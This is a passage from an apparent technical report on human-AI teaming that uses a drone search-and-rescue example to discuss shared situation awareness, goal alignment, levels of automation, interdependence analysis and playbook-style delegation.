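| Teamwork | Perception | Who is directing each drone; which sightings are unresolved and who is checking them | Who is directing each drone; which sightings are unresolved and who is checking them |
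| Teamwork | Comprehension | How a change in the drones' plan would affect the ground team | How an order to one drone would affect the other five |
| Teamwork | Projection | Where each drone will go next, and what would change its route or who directs it | Where each drone will go next, and what would change its route or who directs it |

The two members often need the same fact in different forms. If the walker has a heart condition, the coordinator needs the diagnosis to plan the rescue, while the system can use only the slower walking speed that follows from it. The system needs each battery reading, but the coordinator mainly needs to know when the drone will have to leave.

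The table also applies to only one division of work. If the coordinator takes direct control of the third drone to look under a crag, the coordinator also needs to know about the wind and obstacles around it. The goals stay the same, so the analyst can keep the tree and redo the table for each division the team is likely to use.

### What the machine needs to know about the person

Some entries in the system's column concern the coordinator. The US Air Force paper argues that an autonomous system needs a model of how its human partner understands the situation, so that it can estimate what new information will mean to that person. In the search, the system would need to estimate whether the coordinator has taken in a new sighting to decide whether to repeat the alert.

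The easiest source is the coordinator, who can enter the search priorities directly and tell the system when they intend to take over a drone. The system can also log which alerts the coordinator has opened. Because the coordinator may open an alert without understanding it, the system might ask for a short confirmation before an important step, such as sending a drone away from an unresolved sighting.

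A person's workload is harder for a system to measure. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews several approaches. Heart rate, eye movements and brain activity have had some success as measures of workload, but they also respond to other things. Performance on a small side task, such as pressing a button at intervals, tends to get worse as the main job gets harder. The side task has to be demanding enough to be informative without becoming a distraction, which would be difficult during a rescue.

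Other programs are designed to infer what a person believes or wants. A simple one might infer that the coordinator knows the helicopter's arrival time because it was on the coordinator's screen. Andrews and colleagues found that older rule-based programs could predict some behaviour but were fragile and did not scale well, while newer ones that learn from examples looked more promising. A program can also infer a person's goal by finding the one that best explains their choices. Most tests of that approach have used simplified problems, and many of its algorithms need recorded demonstrations, which a rescue service may not have.

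It isn't clear whether an AI system performs better when it is aware of the operator's state. The National Academies committee lists this as an open research question, and also asks how people would follow the changes that the system then makes to its own behaviour. A cautious designer would start with direct statements and interface logs, and would use an estimate of workload to delay a minor message but not to trigger a handover.

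### Finding what both must know

The analyst finds the shared subset by picking out the items that appear in both columns, and can check each one by asking what would go wrong if the two members held different versions of it. The analyst should also keep the full columns, because Saner et al. (2009) treat both each member's own requirements and the overlap between them as essential parts of SA in a team.

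The search team has exactly eight shared items:

1. **The current search priorities.** If the coordinator has moved the river to the top of the list and the system still has the ridge there, the drones search the wrong place.
2. **The walker's last known position and the time of it.** A new phone signal changes the whole search area, but only for the member that receives it.
3. **How thoroughly the drones have searched each sector.** The system may count a wood as covered after one pass, while the coordinator takes "covered" to mean that nobody is there.
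4. **Which sightings are unresolved, and who is checking each one.** Otherwise both may leave the same sighting to the other.
5. **Who is directing each drone.** This is the item that the McCain's crew lacked for their steering.
6. **Which airspace the helicopter will need, and when.** A mistake here could cause a collision.
7. **When each drone must leave to recharge.** The coordinator may be counting on a drone that is about to go.
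8. **Where each drone will go next, and what would change its route or who directs it.** Without this, a drone that turns away for a good reason looks faulty.

Goals can still conflict when both members understand the first item correctly, but that is a separate problem. Each item is specific enough for a tester to score.

No formula gives the right number of items. According to *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming*, how much awareness a team must share depends partly on how interdependent its tasks are. If the drones searched a separate valley where nobody was on foot and no helicopter would fly, the sixth item would disappear and the seventh would matter less to the coordinator.

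### Four supports for shared awareness

Once a team has listed what its members need to share, it still has to get that information to each person and machine. Endsley and Jones set out four interacting factors that determine whether a team has the awareness it needs: requirements, devices, mechanisms and processes. In *An Investigation of Technology-Mediated Ad Hoc Team Operations*, Strater, Cuevas and colleagues explain each factor and apply the framework to a large military exercise.

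Requirements are the pieces of information each member needs, which the GDTA identifies. Devices, such as displays, radios and shared maps, carry that information. The search team might use one map that shows each drone's controller, next destination and departure time. Mechanisms are the knowledge members use to interpret what they receive, such as shared mental models and common training. A coordinator who has trained with the drones over woodland will not mistake "covered" on the map for "empty". Processes are the team's habits and rules for exchanging, checking and confirming information. A simple rule for the search would be that control of a drone changes only after the receiving side acknowledges the handover.

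Better devices do not guarantee better situation awareness (SA). Strater and colleagues tested whether more advanced technology would help in an exercise with 60 military personnel, who took part in all three two-week sessions, held one a month. The first session used command software of the time. The later ones added satellite imagery and predictive tools, and gave 31 key people a three-screen workspace for sharing plans. Twice a day, the organisers blanked everyone's screens and asked ten questions about the current situation. Overall SA scores fell across the sessions.

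The technology may not have caused the fall. The sessions came in the same order for everyone, so fatigue or harder scenarios could also explain it. Every role was also asked the same questions, so some people may have missed answers that their jobs did not require. But the result does not support the idea that a team can gain shared awareness by adding screens. The participants had diverse backgrounds and had come together for the exercise, so their shared training was limited, and more equipment could not easily make up for that.

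### What a shared mental model adds

Two members with shared SA both know what is happening now, and a shared mental model also lets them work out what will happen in a situation neither has yet reported. Suppose the radio link to the fifth drone fails. Both members know its last position from their shared SA. If the coordinator also knows that a drone without a link climbs, waits two minutes and flies home, no message is necessary. The coordinator can warn the helicopter crew to expect the drone and leave the ground team where it is.

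Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse shared mental models with awareness of the immediate situation. Many questions meant to measure a shared mental model ask about the immediate situation, so a wrong answer may come from a faulty measure or a lapse of attention rather than a flawed shared model.

A field study cited in the review found that, among 71 military combat teams, those whose members had more similar models of the task and of teamwork performed better. Good leadership or long experience could partly explain this correlation, since either might produce both similar models and better performance.

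Andrews and colleagues define mental models by function, so a machine has one if it forms expectations about its environment or teammates that let it act usefully in advance. The drone system has a model of the task by this definition, since it predicts where a walker could be in an hour. Most AI systems built for a single task have no model of the team, because they make no inferences about the people using them. Engineers could add one, perhaps starting with a rule that the coordinator will be slow to answer while talking to the helicopter crew.

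A shared mental model is a stricter requirement, because sharing is a relation between team members. A robot cannot have a shared model by itself, however detailed its picture of its human partner, and the reviewers criticise earlier work for writing as if it could. Establishing that a model is shared requires comparing the robot's expectations with the person's. A machine can have a mental model in the functional sense and can in principle share one with a person, but as of 2022 the reviewers had found no study that took measurements from both the human and AI members of a team, and no measured link between a shared human-AI model and better performance.

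The reviewers thought comparison was difficult partly because an AI could not easily complete a survey or interview. Current language models can do both, but a fluent answer may not describe what the software will do. Comparing predictions is safer. For example, a tester can ask the coordinator what a drone will do if the wind reaches 50 km/h, then run the software with that wind to check the answer.

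That test also shows who has to adapt. Two people can agree on almost any convention if they both follow it, but where engineers have fixed a machine's behaviour, only one expectation is correct and the person has to learn it. Andrews and colleagues argue that, for those parts of the work, the accuracy of the person's model matters as well as its similarity to the machine's.

### Sharing too much and projecting too little

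The National Academies committee recommends displays that fit each role, with filters that let one member call up another's view when necessary. Ideally, the borrowed view shows both the data and what they mean for the other role. A coordinator might display the drones' wind limits when a route changes unexpectedly, then hide them again afterwards. Designers who are unsure what a coordinator will need may be tempted to show everything, but in the search that would mix the eight shared items with six video feeds and the readings from every battery and motor.

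If the software filters out everything that does not serve the current goal, it may hide a fact that should make the coordinator change goals. The helicopter's arrival should therefore stay on the main display while the coordinator is dealing with a sighting.

The opposite mistake is to list the present state thoroughly but leave out projection. Experts unintentionally encourage this because they tend to describe their needs as readings, and existing displays do the same. Suppose that at 17:30 the second drone finds a warm shape beside a stream. The coordinator sends the ground team, which is 40 minutes away, and expects the drone to guide them in at 18:10. But the drone has to leave at 17:50, and the next one is not free until 18:20. Both members may have the sighting, the drone's position and its battery charge right, and the ground team will still arrive in the dark with no drone overhead.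 If the display showed when the drone had to leave and when the next would arrive, the coordinator could immediately ask for another to be moved across.

McDermott and colleagues make predictability a separate requirement from showing what the automation is doing now. In a goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), the analyst can look for missing projection requirements by asking what the person needs to anticipate for each decision. Some decisions concern only the present, and their projection entries can stay empty.

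## Setting shared goals and noticing when they diverge

The coordinator and the drone system could have identical versions of all eight shared items and still act on them in conflicting ways. Suppose both list the river as the top search priority. The coordinator ranked it first because the walker may be lying injured on the bank, and expects the drones to search it slowly and more than once. But the software uses the priorities only to decide which sector to visit first, so the drones make one quick pass along the river and go on to the ridge.

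Definitions of human-AI teams usually mention a common goal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, point out that these definitions don't make clear what sharing a goal with an AI involves, or whether the goal is for a single task or the whole team. A designer has to settle both points before anyone can check whether the goals match.

### What a machine has to share

For design purposes, a machine's goal is the state its software selects actions to bring about. A machine can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything. It shares a person's goal if it works toward the same state, applies the same priorities and limits when targets conflict, and responds the same way when the goal changes. A machine can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third.

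The target can differ even when the priorities match. The coordinator and the software may both rank the searchers' safety above speed, but the coordinator's target is to find the walker and the software's is to fly over every sector once. For most of the afternoon, the two targets lead to the same flights. Then a drone detects a faint warm patch under some trees. The coordinator would want a second look, but the software moves the drone on because a second look adds nothing to coverage.

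*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a traveller who asks a web service for directions. The traveller and the service have the same destination, but the traveller wants the least confusing route, and the service offers only the fastest, the shortest, or one that avoids highways. It has no setting for the least confusing route because what confuses people depends on which roads and landmarks they already know.

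A simulator study by Sarter and Woods, retold by Klein and colleagues, shows a mismatch that appeared only when the goal changed. Pilots had programmed the approach to one runway, including the altitude limits that air traffic control had set for points on the way down. Controllers then moved the landing to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the new runway, the software accepted it and deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 realised too late to keep within the limits. The pilots and the automation had the same target runway throughout, but the pilots assumed that changing the runway would leave the altitude limits in place, and the designers had not built the software to do that.

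These failures need different fixes. If the target is wrong, engineers have to change the software's measure of success. The traveller needs a way to enter a preference that the service doesn't offer. The pilots needed a rule about what carries over when the plan changes, and a display that showed what hadn't carried over.

### Four things to keep aligned

*Autonomous Horizons*, the US Air Force paper, lists four operations that depend on shared SA between airman and machine: agreeing on goals, allocating and reallocating functions, communicating decisions and aligning tasks. In the go-around, tracking the allocation includes knowing how well the pilot and the autopilot can each fly the climb. Each must also learn the other's strategies, plans and actions where their jobs are related. If the pilot decides to turn away from other traffic, the autopilot needs the new heading. To align their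 tasks, each must follow what the other has done and how well that is serving the shared goal. For example, the pilot should raise the landing gear only once the aircraft is climbing.

When the goal changes, the crew usually has to revisit the rest of the list and work out again who is flying and what comes next.

The paper also notes that airmen can program a machine step by step or give it only a high-level goal. Giving only the goal should reduce their workload, but keeping them informed of what the machine is doing and will do then takes extra measures. Stating the goal well also matters more, because a mistake in it affects every step the machine plans.

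Endsley's list covers what has to stay aligned, but research on how people coordinate is more useful for understanding how a crew would notice a misalignment.

### The Basic Compact

The psychologist Herbert Clark described how much two people must do to keep a conversation going. Klein and colleagues extended his account to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They call work a joint activity when the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the other's. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then join the halves are working in parallel, so their work isn't a joint activity.

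Joint activity rests on what the researchers call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination takes. They illustrate it with a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, but Alice does, and she is going somewhere nearby. If she agrees to lead, she gives up some of her own preferences, driving more slowly and passing up a shorter route that would be hard to follow. If either of them wants to leave the convoy, they have to tell the other. Now suppose a friend arranges the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice has agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he decides she is lost and drives off, and she circles back to look for him.

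Klein and colleagues think that definitions of coordination based on a common goal miss some cases, such as two people who are going to different places, or highway drivers, who share little beyond an interest in not crashing. The parties only need to adjust their own goals enough for the joint activity to work. The National Academies glossary defines cooperation in much the same way. A designer can therefore take the shared-goals condition to mean that the person and the machine need the same goal only for the work they do together.

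To keep the compact, the parties must be predictable enough for others to plan around them, and they must be able to redirect one another. They also need common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and can rely on each other to hold. Common ground overlaps with shared situation awareness and shared mental models, but it puts more emphasis on what each party thinks the other knows.

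Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which a captain and first officer misunderstood each other. The researchers had introduced a fuel leak in one wing, but the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make one wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, although the aircraft was handling badly and he was working hard to keep it level. He assumed that the others knew about the leak and took the captain to be asking whether he was coping. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

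Klein and colleagues describe a "fundamental common ground breakdown" in which Alice believes Bob knows something that he doesn't. Bob doesn't realize he is supposed to know it, so he doesn't ask, and Alice takes his silence as confirmation. Automation that never asks questions will give the same false confirmation whenever it lacks information that its human teammates assume it has.

### How much of the compact a machine can keep

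In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (2004), Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues turned the compact into requirements for machines. They concluded that no automation then available or expected could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make, and that a future machine might at best take part as a young child or a novice does.

Some of the requirements can still be met. Engineers can make a machine directable by letting people set explicit limits and enforcing them with separate software, so that a faulty machine cannot bypass them. In the search, a separate program could block any route the planner produced through the helicopter's airspace. A machine with simple behaviour can also be very predictable. Machines become less predictable when they adapt to their operators, who may then hesitate to change their own habits for fear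 of adding to the confusion.

A machine can meet the duty to signal that it is dropping out if it can detect the problem. Outright failure is fairly easy to detect, but warning that a limit is close is harder, as with the autopilot that corrects for ice until it disconnects. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to go off too early or too late. An alarm at 25 per cent battery would be too early for a drone hovering over its base and too late for one with a long flight home into the wind. A better alarm would depend on whether the drone can still finish its assignment and get back. A drone whose radio has failed cannot report anything, so the coordinator's display has to treat a long silence as a withdrawal.

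Common ground is the hardest requirement. The National Academies committee describes a study in which a program and two people worked as a team to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The program could exchange messages in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what its human teammates would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people gradually adopted the program's way of working, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

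The comparison with a young child dates from 2004 and is now partly out of date. Language models can discuss a goal stated in ordinary words and ask what the user meant. A traveller can ask one for the least confusing route and tell it which landmarks are familiar. But fluent language alone does not fix the problem in the aircraft study, where the program failed to offer information at the right time.

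Part of the compact is a willingness to relax one's own goals, which has no obvious counterpart in a drone. The people who build and run the system have to make that commitment for the drone, for example by letting the coordinator override the coverage target.

### A procedure for setting and checking goals

The following procedure combines the Air Force paper's advice to display the machine's current goals and assumptions with Klein and colleagues' findings on how common ground fails. Its parts have some support, but nobody has tested the full procedure.

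1. State the purpose, the target, the priorities and the limits. A goal-directed task analysis will already have produced most of these. For the search, the coordinator might enter: "Find the walker alive, before dark if possible. Search the riverbank thoroughly, even if the ridge has to wait. Stay out of the helicopter's airspace."
2. Have the machine restate the goal as decisions. The coordinator could ask where the drones will go if fog is about to reach the ridge and the river is unfinished. Simpler automation can list the target and limits in force after every entry, and mark any limit that the entry has removed.
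3. Agree on the events that force a recheck. In the search, these might be a new phone signal, a change in the helicopter's arrival time, the loss of a drone, or a relief coordinator taking over. At each recheck, establish which priorities and limits still apply.
4. Report progress against the goal as well as activity.

The first step should include the purpose because even a clear instruction can be misunderstood. In one of Klein and colleagues' examples, a speaker asks an assistant to send a colleague the "presentation" from an earlier conference, so that the colleague can give it again in Vienna. The assistant sends the slides but not the handouts for the exercise. The researchers doubt that a rule about reporting back would have helped much, because the assistant was sure what the word meant and had no reason to go into detail. They think the speaker should have explained that the colleague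 was to run the same session.

Their doubt is also a reason to ask the machine what it will do. If a program repeats "search the riverbank thoroughly", the coordinator learns only that it received the words. If it replies that the drones will leave for the ridge after one pass, the coordinator can see the mismatch. With a language model, somebody should also compare the answer with the route the software actually plans, because an agent can satisfy the wording of a task and miss its purpose.

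A flight from Dallas to Miami shows why a handover should trigger a recheck. The airline's dispatcher rerouted the aircraft around a line of thunderstorms, and the first air traffic control centre approved. The next centre, which lacked full information about the weather, put the flight back on its original route. The captain accepted this, assuming that the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher considered the matter closed and was busy with about 30 other aircraft. The flight circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them to land. Everyone wanted the aircraft to reach Miami safely, but the first controller had passed on the new route without the reason for it.

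The last step matters because activity can look like success. Suppose the search area has ten sectors, and the coordinator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the walker is in the two wooded ones by the river. The drones have flown over the other eight, where their cameras would spot a person nine times in ten. A display of activity would show the search as 80 per cent complete, but the chance that the drones would have found the walker by now is only 36 per cent (90 per cent of the 40 per cent chance that the walker is in those eight sectors). A coordinator who sees the 36 per cent figure is more likely to ask why the drones have left the river until last.

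*Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a shared display called Goal Terrain. It would show goals and subgoals, the progress made on each, and whether each still looks achievable. It would also describe each alert by the goals it affects. The display is a concept with no test results so far.

Checking whether goals still match takes time, and rechecking after every minor alert would be worse than never rechecking. A go-around leaves no time for discussion. The go-around switch works because designers and pilots agreed beforehand what pressing it would mean, and other urgent changes of goal need the same preparation.

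Some divergences will still get past the agreed checks. The first sign is usually that the machine does something that seems to make no sense. Klein and colleagues observe that people tend to explain such surprises away, and that their explanations become more elaborate as the anomalies build up. It is more useful to ask which goal would make the machine's action sensible. For example, a drone that seems broken because it leaves a promising sighting of the walker may be acting reasonably on a goal of covering the map. The National Academies committee suggests that AI could help by alerting a team to conflicting goals, but reports that little is known about how to keep goals aligned in large teams that change over time.

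### Tools or teammates?

Much of this vocabulary comes from human teams, and some researchers think it should not be used to describe machines. William Clancey, whose objection Klein and colleagues report, would call a software agent an assistant because, in his view, true collaboration requires a project of one's own and not just an assigned task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertool". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider, whose work inspired the idea of the computer as a partner, and Douglas Engelbart, who saw the computer as a way to extend people's own abilities. Critics of "teammate" worry that the word leads people to trust a machine as they would a colleague and to let it share the blame.

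People who defend calling machines teammates start from interdependence, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues put at the centre of design in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. A hammer works without information about the carpenter's plans, but six drones that choose their own routes around a ground team and a helicopter need information about what those crews plan to do. When McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, asked other human factors researchers about the term in an online forum, Endsley gave the National Academies committee's reasons for keeping it. The committee argued that AI can meet the definition of a team member, that the idea of a team draws attention to adaptability and mutual backup, and that more capable technology needs more coordination with people. Endsley also conceded that very little AI at the time acted like a teammate. Nancy Cooke, another contributor, suggested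 thinking of machine teammates as members of another species.

The best evidence on responsibility complicates the critics' case. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 participants, who considered a mistake by a two-member team processing bank loans. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as having less autonomy. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that human.

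Those results count against the prediction that people will blame the machine to protect themselves, at least in imagined cases. They don't test the effect of the word "teammate", because the researchers described both kinds of pair as teams. They also raise the opposite worry, that people may take the blame for decisions they had little chance to catch.

The critics have a stronger case about trust. Stephanie Tulk Jesso, in McCarthy's thread, cited a 2014 study in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a human name and voice. That study tested human-like features, not the word "teammate", but the National Academies committee, which defends the word, agrees that giving an AI such features is misleading. The word "tool" can mislead too. Michael Rayo, a systems engineer in the same thread, warned that it hides how much a machine that interprets data can change what its users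 notice and think.

Others have looked for a better word than "teammate". *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) models the relationship on soldiers and their dogs. The human handler treats the AI with care and helps repair it, but gives the orders and bears the responsibility. Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick". Hughes and Habli give a different reason not to rely on any single label. They sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams by features such as leadership and interdependence, and found five distinct types of team. In one paper, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building, and in another, two people and an AI photographed targets from the air. A finding about "teammates" in one of these settings may not hold in the other.

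The design conditions still apply without the word "team". *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) gives two basic requirements that don't depend on it. People must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. The goal-checking procedure can also be written as a plain specification. The software displays its target, priorities and limits, accepts changes to them, lists anything that a change has removed, and reports when it can no longer finish the job.

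Designers may forget to specify behaviour that people take for granted in a good colleague, such as passing on a fact before anyone asks for it. The program in the aircraft study did not do this. A designer who finds "teammate" useful for thinking of such behaviour can use the word in early discussions, then write each expectation into the specification as a requirement. The specification should also name the person who is responsible for the drones while the software is flying them, since neither word makes that clear.

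## Dividing the work and changing the division during a task

After naming the coordinator as the person responsible for the drones, the designer still has to decide which parts of each function to automate, how detailed the coordinator's instructions will be, and who may change the arrangement during the search. These choices affect what the coordinator will know when the software returns control of a drone, and therefore how long a safe handover takes.

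### Which part of a function to automate

Searching a sector involves collecting camera images, working out what they show, choosing where to look next, and flying there. Software can take over any of these stages and leave the rest to the coordinator. A scale of levels of automation lists the possible ways to divide the stages between them. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* names a range from fully manual control through implementation aiding, decision aiding and supervisory control to full autonomy. With implementation aiding, the person decides and the machine carries out the decision. Under supervisory control, the machine does the whole job while a person watches and can step in.

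Designers traditionally gave each task entirely to either a person or a machine. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

The National Academies committee drew some general lessons from the studies that followed. Applied to the search, they look like this.

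| What the software does | Example from the search | Effect on SA and workload | Recovery when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers and combines information | Marks warm shapes on one map | Most likely to improve SA | Least likely to suffer |
| Advises on a decision | Recommends which sighting to check first | Can help if the coordinator easily understands the basis for the advice | Poor advice may bias the coordinator's own judgment |
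| Carries out the coordinator's decisions | Flies a drone to a point the coordinator picks | Less manual work, but perhaps more monitoring | May suffer if the software is unreliable |
| Performs the whole function | Picks the sector, flies there and interprets the images | Lowest SA; low workload while it works | Most likely to suffer |

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared something close to the first and last rows in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 students run a simulated air traffic control sector. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by changing the altitude of one aircraft in each pair. For the other half, it highlighted every pair flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether the two aircraft would come too close. Both versions missed the same six of 30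 conflicts.

Students with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer than students with highlighting to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, although both groups caught about the same proportion. This fits the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps until it fails. The students with highlighting had to keep projecting flight paths, so they were probably better prepared to spot a pair that the automation had overlooked. But the study didn't measure situation awareness, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The students with highlighting also raised more false alarms.

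A cautious designer would therefore automate information gathering first and want a stronger reason before automating choices and actions. The committee gives an example of such a reason from cybersecurity, where an attack may leave no time for a person to act.

### How long the automation stays in charge

The level of automation and the time it runs can be varied separately. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both. Participants controlled a changing simulated task while monitoring a second task. The automation ran for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and participants worked by hand for the rest. The study compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control.

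*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Thirty people took part, and the second task was watching a gauge. The five levels ran from "batch processing", in which the person makes the decisions and the computer carries them out, to full automation.

The level of automation affected situation awareness (SA) and main-task performance more than the share of time under automation did. Performance was best with batch processing. Intermediate levels improved SA but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time under automation had more effect on how demanding the main task felt and how well people monitored the gauge. They monitored it better when they spent more time under automation.

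These results suggest treating the level and the duration of automation as separate tools. If the coordinator is overloaded with radio calls, letting the software run the drones for longer may help more than letting it make more of the decisions. But the benefits did not simply add up, since the time share that was best overall was not the best one for batch processing. A team would therefore have to test its chosen combination. The experiment also shows that better awareness doesn't always improve routine performance, and its value may appear only when the person has to take over.

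Frequent switching also causes problems. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* examined people who had to track a target, manage fuel and monitor systems while automation came and went, and concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because cycle length no longer affected tracking in the 15 seconds just after each automated spell. Kaber and Endsley also thought that longer spells than researchers had previously studied might help. In the search, a designer could set a minimum time before the software may hand the same drone back again, with an exception for emergencies.

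### Are people and machines interchangeable?

Critics object that a scale of levels treats people and machines as substitutes, as if a designer could move work from one to the other without changing anything else. But a coordinator who stops flying a drone has to start supervising it, which requires different information and skills. Other critics say the scales are unscientific or assume a fixed division of work. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists further complaints that Kaber discussed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question.

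In replies published in 2018, which the National Academies committee summarises, Kaber and Endsley argued that levels of automation give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how a person and a machine can share control of a function. They said that levels also let researchers study systematically how automation affects situation awareness, workload and performance, and that levels can change during a task. They added that anyone who automates a function has to choose how much of it to automate, whether or not they use a scale.

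The 2004 experiment supports the reply about fixed divisions, since its participants moved between manual and automated control. The claim about studying effects systematically is harder to judge, because Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the predicted effects among expert nuclear crews. None of the replies fully answers the complaint about substitution. A level can specify that the software proposes a route and the coordinator approves it, but not what the coordinator must see to judge the route or how to change part of it.

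Designers still use levels, partly to give different professions a common vocabulary. *Designing by Degree* extends an eight-level NASA scale and combines it with reusable patterns for human-machine teamwork. It also concedes that many existing scales fit poorly with the decision-making models people use to reason about responsibility.

### Interdependence analysis

The main rival method starts from what team members need from one another. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al.) defines interdependence as the relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage their dependencies. Some dependencies are required, as when a robot cannot lift a heavy object without help. Others are optional, such as a warning that it has started to rain. In the researchers' experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage the optional kind.

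For the analysis, the designer breaks the task into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each requires. The designer then makes a table of alternative ways to staff each subtask, with one member performing it and the others supporting. The colour of each cell shows what a member can contribute.

| Colour | The performer | A supporting member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make it more efficient |
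| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the necessary capacity, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colours show where help is necessary or useful. For each relationship that the designer decides to support, three tests then determine what the interface has to provide:

- **Observability:** can each member see what it needs to know about the other's status and about the task?
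- **Predictability:** can each member anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them?
- **Directability:** can each member influence what the other does?

Johnson et al. demonstrate the method on a robot built by another researcher, Terrence Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not reliably judge whether it could drive through one. A person could help with that judgment, so they rate the robot yellow as performer and the person yellow as support. The person had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask for help before it went on, and the person's answer had to change what the robot did. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the person didn't answer in time, the robot decided on its own.

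The drones' search for warm shapes under trees follows the same pattern. The software sometimes misses a person or mistakes a deer for one, and the coordinator, who can also make mistakes, can still improve on its judgment. The coordinator therefore needs to see the image, know that the drone will wait for an answer, and be able to order another pass. If the drone flies on before the coordinator can reply, they are not actually sharing the job.

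Johnson's team used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle. Because of a communication delay of at least half a second, an operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team concentrated on making the walking software reliable. They left recognising the hose to the operator, who could do it easily. Neither the robot nor the operator could always place the robot's hand correctly, so the team made it possible for either to do it and could switch if one failed.

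Johnson's team won with 52 points, ahead of a runner-up with 39, in a field of 26 qualifying teams. DARPA had restricted communication to encourage autonomy, and the team chose to accept a penalty for communicating more. The win shows that the method can produce a capable system under difficult conditions, but the method may not have caused the win, since the teams also differed in their software and the skill of their operators.

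A designer can use research on levels to anticipate some of the ways an arrangement may affect a person's awareness, and interdependence analysis to identify what the arrangement needs in order to work. The analysis is less informative about the effort of coordination, which Johnson et al. acknowledge they did not directly address. Each alternative the designer supports gives people another arrangement to learn and keep track of. Each new feature can also create new dependencies, so the designer has to revisit the table as the system develops.

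### How finely to instruct the machine

The person also needs a way to tell the machine what to do. The coordinator could steer each drone by hand, program its route and height, call up a prepared plan, or state only the goal of finding the walker before dark. The National Academies committee calls this level of detail the granularity of control. Programming gives precise results but can take a lot of work, often when the person is already busy.

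Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a middle option that works like a sports team's playbook. A play is a template for behaviour that is known to work for a particular goal. The coordinator calls a play and can add restrictions or leave the remaining choices to the software. In the studies the committee reviewed, playbooks reduced workload, even in unpredictable conditions and in situations the plays were not designed for. Users also found them easy to understand.

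Miller argued that a play can act as a contract, with the machine reporting its performance against the terms. Suppose the search team has a play called "riverbank sweep", in which two drones fly along the river twice, in opposite directions. They report any warm shape before moving on, stay out of the helicopter's airspace, and finish by 17:30. The software chooses the speed and the spacing between the drones.

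Halfway through, the software calculates that one drone will have to recharge and that the second pass will end at 17:40. Because the play includes a finishing time, the software can report that the search will finish ten minutes late, and why. The coordinator can accept the delay, send another drone or drop the second pass. If the coordinator had only asked for a thorough search of the river, the software might have had no reason to report the delay, since it would not have broken any agreed term. A coordinator who had programmed every leg by hand would probably have had to work out the delay themselves.

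The play also makes the delegation more transparent because its terms are explicit. For example, it specifies two passes, so the software cannot count one quick pass as a finished search.

Coarser instructions can still lower awareness. A coordinator who calls "riverbank sweep" can skip most of the thinking about wind, trees and the helicopter that plotting each leg requires, much as the drivers in Endsley and Kiris's experiment could accept a recommendation without thinking it through. Coarse instructions also let people queue more work in advance, and the committee warns that SA may then decrease and people may be less likely to notice when they should intervene. The conditions that made the third play in a queue sensible may have changed by the time the drones start it.

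This is a reasoned concern, and the committee lists the effect of playbooks on SA as a gap in the research. In the meantime, a designer could divide long plays at points where the coordinator's judgment matters. For example, the software might show the coverage after the first pass and prompt the coordinator to decide whether to fly the second. Each check restores some of the workload that the play saved, so checks belong where the coordinator's decision could change the plan.

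### Who may change the division

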